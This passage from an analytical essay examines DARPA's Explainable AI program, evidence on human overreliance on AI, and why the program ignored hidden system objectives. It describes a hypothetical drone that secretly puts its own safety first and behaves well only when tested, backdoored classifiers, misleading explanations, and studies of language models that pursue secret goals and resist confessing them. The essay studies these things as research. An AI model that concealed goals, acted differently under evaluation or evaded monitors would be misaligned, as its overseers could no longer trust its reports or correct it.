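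However, defenders make the premise untestable if they blame every failure on the explanation after seeing the result. They have to say beforehand which explanation should help which users with which task. The account based on the effort of checking makes such predictions, and Vasconcelos and colleagues registered most of theirs in advance. Two predictions in the first study failed. Explanations did not clearly reduce overreliance in medium mazes, and their effect in the hardest mazes did not clearly depend on how much a participant likes demanding mental work. The remaining claim, that some explanations reduce overreliance on some tasks, is narrower than DARPA's original hope. A developer has to test each explanation to find out whether it helps.

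### From online participants to analysts and soldiers

Almost none of this evidence comes from the operators DARPA had in mind. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used lay people or online workers, and that many used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Bansal and colleagues cautioned that their results might not apply to experts in high-stakes work.

Professionals might do better. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. An analyst who knows what a weapons convoy looks like can check an explanation against that knowledge, and has much more at stake than a study participant offered a 50-cent bonus.

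But expertise is not a dependable safeguard. Knowledge of mushrooms made no difference to performance in the Austrian group's first experiment, and Raees and Papangelis listed domain knowledge among the influences that had harmed appropriate reliance. High stakes may not be enough either. Lives depended on the Patriot crews' decisions, and they still followed their system, partly because they had little time and few other sources to check it against. In the terms of the maze experiments, checking was very hard, even though catching an error would have been extremely valuable.

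Military users may also get less feedback than the participants in these experiments. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every item whether they had been right, which is probably how people came to discount the system on book reviews. An analyst may wait months to learn whether a report was correct, or never find out. The systems in these experiments were also wrong between 16% and 35% of the time, often enough to keep people alert, whereas a military user of a system that rarely fails may see no errors for weeks.

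Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied reliance in a security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries and offered them advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make new operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. The participants were members of the public, so the experiment only suggests how soldiers might behave.

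### Maven and the strike on Minab

The most serious recent allegation of military overreliance on AI concerns Maven, an AI targeting system made by the software company Palantir. US forces used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) cites press reports, sourced to US officials, that attributed the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by 26 November.

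*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reported Palantir's position that nothing shows its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported that month.

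The officials' claims and Palantir's denial could both be true, because software can work as designed on old information while people rely too much on its output. Hurried checking is plausible at 1,000 targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds. But many people worked at once, so that average does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

If old intelligence was the main cause, the usual kind of explanation might not have helped. A system could correctly show that a building matched the records of a military site, and a user who checked the match would confirm it. It would have been more useful to show the age of the records, or a recent photograph next to the old one, so that the user could compare them in seconds. To find out whether anyone over-relied on Maven, the Pentagon's investigators would need to know what the system recommended, what its users saw, what warnings they had, and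 how much time they had to act on those warnings.

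## Why hidden system objectives were not part of the problem

A system can give bad advice while still doing the job its users gave it, for example because records are stale, pictures are dark or a case is unfamiliar. DARPA's program dealt with failures of this kind. A system could also give bad advice because it is pursuing a different objective, but the program included no task or measure designed to detect that.

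### What counts as a hidden objective

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a system's behaviour, differs from the goal its users and developers believe it has, and does not show in ordinary use. A system has a goal in this sense if its choices tend towards the same outcome in many situations and it takes another route to that outcome when something blocks the first, whether or not the system is conscious.

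Suppose a search drone reports that a gully is empty when a missing walker is lying in it. That false report could have at least five causes.

| Fault | Why the drone reported an empty gully |
|---|---|
| Error | The picture was too dark to make out the walker. |
| Bias | The walker is a child, and the drone misses children more often than adults. |
| Shortcut | The drone learned to look for bright jackets, which most people in its training pictures wore, and this jacket is grey. |
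| Backdoor | An attacker tampered with the training data so that a certain symbol makes the drone report "empty", then painted the symbol on a rock. |
| Hidden objective | The drone learned to put returning undamaged ahead of finding anyone, so it stayed out of the windy gully. |

These categories overlap. A shortcut can cause a bias, and an attacker could plant a backdoor that switches on a new objective. But an engineer can usually describe an error, a bias, a shortcut or a simple backdoor by listing the inputs that produce wrong answers. For the drone with the hidden objective, the items on that list would seem unrelated. It stays out of windy gullies, flies too high near power lines and turns back early when large birds are nearby. Only by knowing the goal could the engineer see what connects these cases and predict what the drone will do near a hazard that nobody has tested.

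An objective can stay hidden because nobody has flown the drone in conditions where safety and searching conflict, or because the system behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, such as the clean graphics of a simulator. Only the second case resembles a system concealing its goal.

The definition excludes the go-arounds that surprised airline crews in the Defense Science Board's example, because engineers had programmed that goal deliberately.

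### The silence in DARPA's documents

In the technical part of the solicitation, DARPA treated a system's objective as something the bidders would supply. Data analytics teams had to state the classification function their system would learn, and autonomy teams had to state the decision policies and mission tasks. DARPA did not ask anyone to check whether a system had learned the stated objective or a different one that produced the same results.

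The slides and speaking notes for bidders do not cover hidden objectives. None of DARPA's six user questions is about a system's aims, and DARPA repeated the questions unchanged in November 2017. Gunning and Aha did not discuss hidden objectives in 2019, and neither did the program's managers in their 2021 retrospective.

This inference rests on DARPA's silence, so it shows only that hidden objectives were not part of the problem the agency posed in public. People at the agency may still have thought about them. The managers never gave a reason for leaving them out, so any explanation has to be inferred.

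The managers did recall a related fear in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). In 2015, they wrote, the popular press was full of speculation about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and a coming "AI Apocalypse", and everyone wanted to know how to understand, trust and manage these inscrutable systems. They thought that by 2021 the apocalypse had faded from an imminent danger to "a distant curiosity".

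The managers therefore knew about the fear and connected it with the demand for explanations. They attributed the change to a more accurate understanding of what deep learning could do. But they were writing about a catastrophe, and a hidden objective can be much more modest. Users would want to know if a travel assistant secretly favoured one airline, even though this would threaten nobody's survival.

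### Work that came close

PARC's team wanted its explanations to convey a drone's goals. According to Gunning and Aha, the explanations were also meant to show what information the system used and whether it understood how things work. A neural network learned to fly the drone, and a cognitive model translated the patterns it learned into terms people use. The explanation interface then divided the flight path on a map into segments it could explain. An operator might read that the drone detoured to avoid an obstacle.

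That would be useful, but the translation was meant to match the behaviour the network had learned. If two goals lead to the same flights, both fit that behaviour equally well, and the cognitive model could include the wrong one.

UCLA's system offered explanations at three levels: the parts of a scene, the causes of events, and the utility behind a decision, or the value the system assigns to outcomes. A hypothetical household robot might explain that it left the dishes because it assigns more value to clearing the floor. But UCLA's developers built the structure that holds these values, so an explanation would reveal a hidden objective only if the objective were stored there.

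Carnegie Mellon's work on poisoned classifiers came closest to a search for hidden behaviour. An attacker poisons a classifier by tampering with its training so that it gives a wrong label when a trigger appears, such as a coloured patch in a picture, but otherwise works normally. Turek described a tool that helps a person find such triggers by generating altered images that change the classifier's answer. The user picks a suspicious colour or crops a suspicious patch from these images, adds it to other images, and checks whether the answers change for those too.

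The team worked with TrojAI, a program on such attacks run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated systems alone. The team also found that someone can exploit a poisoned classifier without knowing the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker are also a threat.

This tool's user is suspicious from the start, unlike DARPA's analyst, who wants to know whether to believe a recommendation. The method also looks for one kind of fault, a pattern that flips a label, so it would not find the drone's preference for staying undamaged, which has no single trigger.

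Hoffman and colleagues, the psychology team, wrote that users should be able to anticipate when recommendations "should not be followed even though they appear trustworthy". They also wanted users to explore how people can spoof deep neural networks. But in spoofing, an outsider fools the network, whereas a system with a hidden objective may mislead its own user.

The team reviewed questions about honesty when it put together its trust scale. It merged the statements about deception and intent into one about wariness. It also reviewed a scale for robots with items on how often the machine will "tell the truth" and "perform exactly as instructed". The team listed both items among those that seemed appropriate for explainable AI, but neither appears in the scale it recommended.

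### Possible reasons for the omission

The program's developers had little reason to wonder about hidden goals. Many of their systems were classifiers that detected pedestrians or answered questions about pictures, with no apparent goal beyond those tasks. The agents played games such as *StarCraft II* or operated in simulators, and their developers knew the scoring rules because they had chosen them.

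This reason is weaker for the program's reinforcement-learning agents. Developers set the reward, but training determines what the agent learns to do to get it. Oregon State's war-game agent still predicted heavy penalties for hitting allies when it was attacking enemies, an unintended leftover from training. This was a faulty prediction rather than a different goal, but it shows that developers can be wrong about what an agent has learned even when they chose its reward. DARPA also justified the program by pointing to future systems that would "perceive, learn, decide, and act on their own", which could more plausibly have goals than a bicycle detector.

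The idea that an AI system might hide its objective was already known. Nick Bostrom's widely read book *Superintelligence* (2014) had described an AI system that cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goal once it is strong.

The sponsor's needs probably mattered as well. The military wanted people to use AI systems, and to use them properly. DARPA worried about getting too little out of good machines, and it kept the program's scope narrow. It did not want research on user modelling or personalisation for its own sake, although both might improve an explanation. A search for hidden objectives would have been even further removed from the analyst's daily work.

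However, proper use depends on what a system is trying to do, as the Defense Science Board had warned two months before the solicitation. An agency concerned with proper use therefore had a reason to ask about goals. The sponsor's needs are a better explanation for why other questions came first than for why the question about goals is missing.

Other programs on related problems cannot explain why DARPA left hidden objectives out of the solicitation, because Assured Autonomy, GARD and TrojAI all began after August 2016. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program worked on showing that systems with learned components stay safe, and its GARD program worked on defending machine learning against deceptive inputs. The three programs were also mostly about attackers and safety requirements, but a drone with a hidden objective may have no attacker behind it and can satisfy every requirement that its developers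 thought to write down.

The program's psychology grew out of research on automation, which makes mistakes but does not mislead anyone on purpose. Most of the statements in the recommended trust scale came from a questionnaire about learning to use cruise control. Hoffman and colleagues also objected to an older scale's statement that "the system has integrity" because nobody had explained what it would mean for a machine to act with integrity, which is a reasonable objection for a system like cruise control.

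But the older research included the necessary ideas, such as the distinction in Lee and See's review between trusting someone's competence and trusting their motives. The psychology team chose not to use these ideas in its scale. Its choices help explain the program's measures, but not how DARPA originally defined the problem, because DARPA wrote the solicitation before selecting the team.

Finally, experiments on reliance need a known right answer, which researchers cannot easily supply for an objective nobody knows about. Turek raised a related problem in 2021 when he asked how to evaluate decision-making "when there is no right answer". He proposed giving the same difficult scenarios to an AI system and a group of trusted people, then measuring how closely its pattern of choices matched theirs. This would detect a system whose different priorities affected its choices in those scenarios,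 but a system that made the same choices as the group for different reasons would still get a high score.

Researchers can make sure a test has a known right answer by planting the fault themselves. During the program, people who studied poisoned classifiers were already inserting a backdoor, giving the model to someone else and seeing whether that person found it. A similar experiment with a hidden objective would have been harder with the systems of 2016, but the need for a right answer did not rule it out.

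Only reasons that already applied in August 2016 can explain why DARPA posed the problem as it did. This makes the simplicity of the systems and the military's concern with proper use more likely explanations, as both are visible in the solicitation. The psychology team's background and the later programs better explain why nobody added the question of hidden objectives afterwards.

### A drone that passes every test

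The drone that prioritises returning undamaged over finding people can serve as a test of the program's measures. Suppose its developers rewarded it for finding people and penalised it for damage, and they believe it prioritises finding people. Every test flight is in fair weather, when a thorough search doesn't risk damage, so the drone searches thoroughly.

A second network generates the drone's explanations, an approach DARPA had suggested. The developers trained this network on operators' ratings, so it produces explanations that operators like. It might also use a model of each operator's beliefs, which Berkeley's team proposed for choosing the most useful explanations. If the drone skips a gully, the network will generate an explanation that the walker is unlikely to have gone that way. This set-up doesn't require the drone to plan a deception.

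| Measure | Result in the tests | What could expose the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance | Finds as many people as the best drones | Flights on which searching is risky for the drone |
| Explanation goodness | Clear, detailed and plausible | Judges who experiment on the drone as well as reading |
| Explanation satisfaction | High, because the developers trained for it | Almost nothing |
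| Mental model | Operators predict its flights correctly | Predictions about risky flights |
| Task performance | Operators find walkers sooner | Missions with real hazards |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | High trust that matches a good record | A visible failure |
| Correctability | No errors to correct | An attempt to change the drone's priorities |

The drone would do well on every measure, and its satisfaction score would be misleading, because the network that conceals the objective also receives the high ratings.

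The mental-model test has the best chance of revealing a hidden objective. An operator who thinks the drone is looking for people and one who thinks it is protecting itself will make the same predictions in fair weather. They will disagree about a windy gully, and a single flight there could show who is right, but the evaluator has to include one. If 2% of realistic missions involve a conflict between searching and safety, a random sample of 30 missions has about a 45% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 0.45), and a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance. Even then, if the drone skips the gully, the evaluator might record this as an ordinary error.

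Some of the program's own techniques might do better. If the drone chose its route by adding up separate predictions for people found and damage suffered, Oregon State's reward bars would show damage outweighing everything else. But the bars would show this only because the developers had named damage as a reward, and an objective nobody had named would have no bar. Similarly, Charles River's experiments could show that the risk of damage drives the drone's choices only if someone had thought to include risk among the concepts to vary.

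If the drone could also tell a test from a real mission, it would search windy gullies whenever the evaluator was watching, so adding risky flights to the tests would not help. Every measure based on its behaviour in tests would give a false result. The evaluator would have to examine the drone's internal workings, watch real missions without leaving any sign of a test, or get an honest answer about its goals.

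### Explanations that hide what matters

Experimental evidence indicates that a pleasing explanation can win trust for a system that people would reject if they saw how it worked. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied this in *How do I fool you?* using bail decisions. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students most strongly rejected race and gender, and most strongly favored earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

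The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the jail and court record. It predicted correctly for 83% of the defendants in a test set. Because the model consisted of readable if-then rules, the researchers could show it directly to some participants. The others saw one of three explanations that a program had generated by imitating the model's answers. In all, 41 students said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

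| What participants saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and court record | Agrees with the model | Participants who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the welcome facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten people, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had also warned participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

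The method works because facts about people are correlated. If a postcode largely reveals a person's race, rules about postcodes can reproduce the answers of a model that uses race. Lakkaraju and Bastani measured this kind of agreement, which they called fidelity:

fidelity = 1 − share of cases in which the explanation and the model give different answers

Fidelity is a weaker property than faithfulness. The researchers proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead. In their proof, two facts always have the same value. The model uses the one people object to, and the explanation mentions the other.

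The bail model had no hidden objective. It predicted what its developers wanted, using facts that people thought it should not use. The researchers deliberately made the explanations misleading by programming them to leave out the unwelcome facts. In the drone's case, training on operators' ratings could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tried a remedy with six more participants, who could use an interactive tool to ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. This supports the psychology team's view that users should explore a system for themselves, although six people are very few, and they already knew that race was worth asking about. An operator who did not suspect the drone's objective would not know to ask about damage.

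### Asking a system about its goals

PARC's idea of explaining goals would be a direct solution if the system answered honestly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested this by giving OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 an ordinary task along with secret instructions. In one case, the model had to book travel for conference visitors. Its instructions were to choose only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more, and to keep this secret from the user.

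When the researchers asked the model afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, it never admitted to having one. They then trained it on 770 short examples in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and truthfully said whether its answer was correct. None of the examples involved a secret objective, but after this training the model nearly always admitted to its own.

Li and colleagues summarised the results with the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Recall is the share of models with a hidden objective that confess, and precision is the share of confessions that are true:

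F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score rose from 0 to 0.98. When the model had no hidden objective, it falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task. The training made the model more honest under questioning but didn't stop it from pursuing the secret task, and it remained just as capable of completing that task and avoiding detection by an automated monitor.

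This is encouraging for anyone who wants systems to explain their goals, but the model's objective was written in its instructions, so an honest answer only had to repeat them. The drone's objective came from training and isn't written down anywhere. A system might be unable to report such a goal even if its developers had trained it to be honest.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came nearer to that situation. They trained 56 versions of open language models to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to confess. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version and made ten guesses about what was wrong. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

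The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with its best tool. That tool had another model write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The idea is that a model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when it isn't answering as one.

Tools that examine or alter a model's internal activity did less well overall, although some helped with certain models. One was supposed to push models towards honesty, but it lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Results also depended heavily on how the models were trained. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from demonstrations, and hardly at all when those models had also received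 the stronger training against confessing.

Some of the planted behaviours were habits that showed in ordinary replies, and the investigator found those easily. They would not count as hidden objectives by the definition used here, so the overall figures probably overstate how often the investigator would find one. The investigator also knew there was something to find and could guess ten times. DARPA's operator would have neither advantage and would be busy looking for the walker. A more capable investigator might do better than this one.

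### The case for the narrower question

A defender of the program can reply that it addressed the problem DARPA set, which was how analysts and operators could rely appropriately on systems they could not inspect. That problem matters even if no system has a hidden objective. The Patriot shootdowns happened even though the system's software had no aims of its own. An operator could have proof that a drone's objective is to find people and still not know that it cannot detect them under trees.

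The defender can add that an operator is the wrong person to look for hidden objectives, because the search takes time, special tools and suspicion, none of which suits someone carrying out a mission. Specialists could examine the system before deployment, and the operator could then rely on their work.

This is a good defence of the program's scope, but a weaker defence of DARPA's account of success, which depended on the unstated assumption that a system pursues the objective its developers gave it. If that assumption is false, an operator who has watched a hundred fair-weather flights and sends the drone to a windy gully still counts as having appropriate trust. Had DARPA stated the assumption, anyone reading a favourable evaluation would have known that it still needed checking, even if the explanations satisfied the operator. The work on poisoned classifiers suggests that the program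 could have made room for such checks, since Carnegie Mellon's team began searching for hidden faults once it had a suitable problem.
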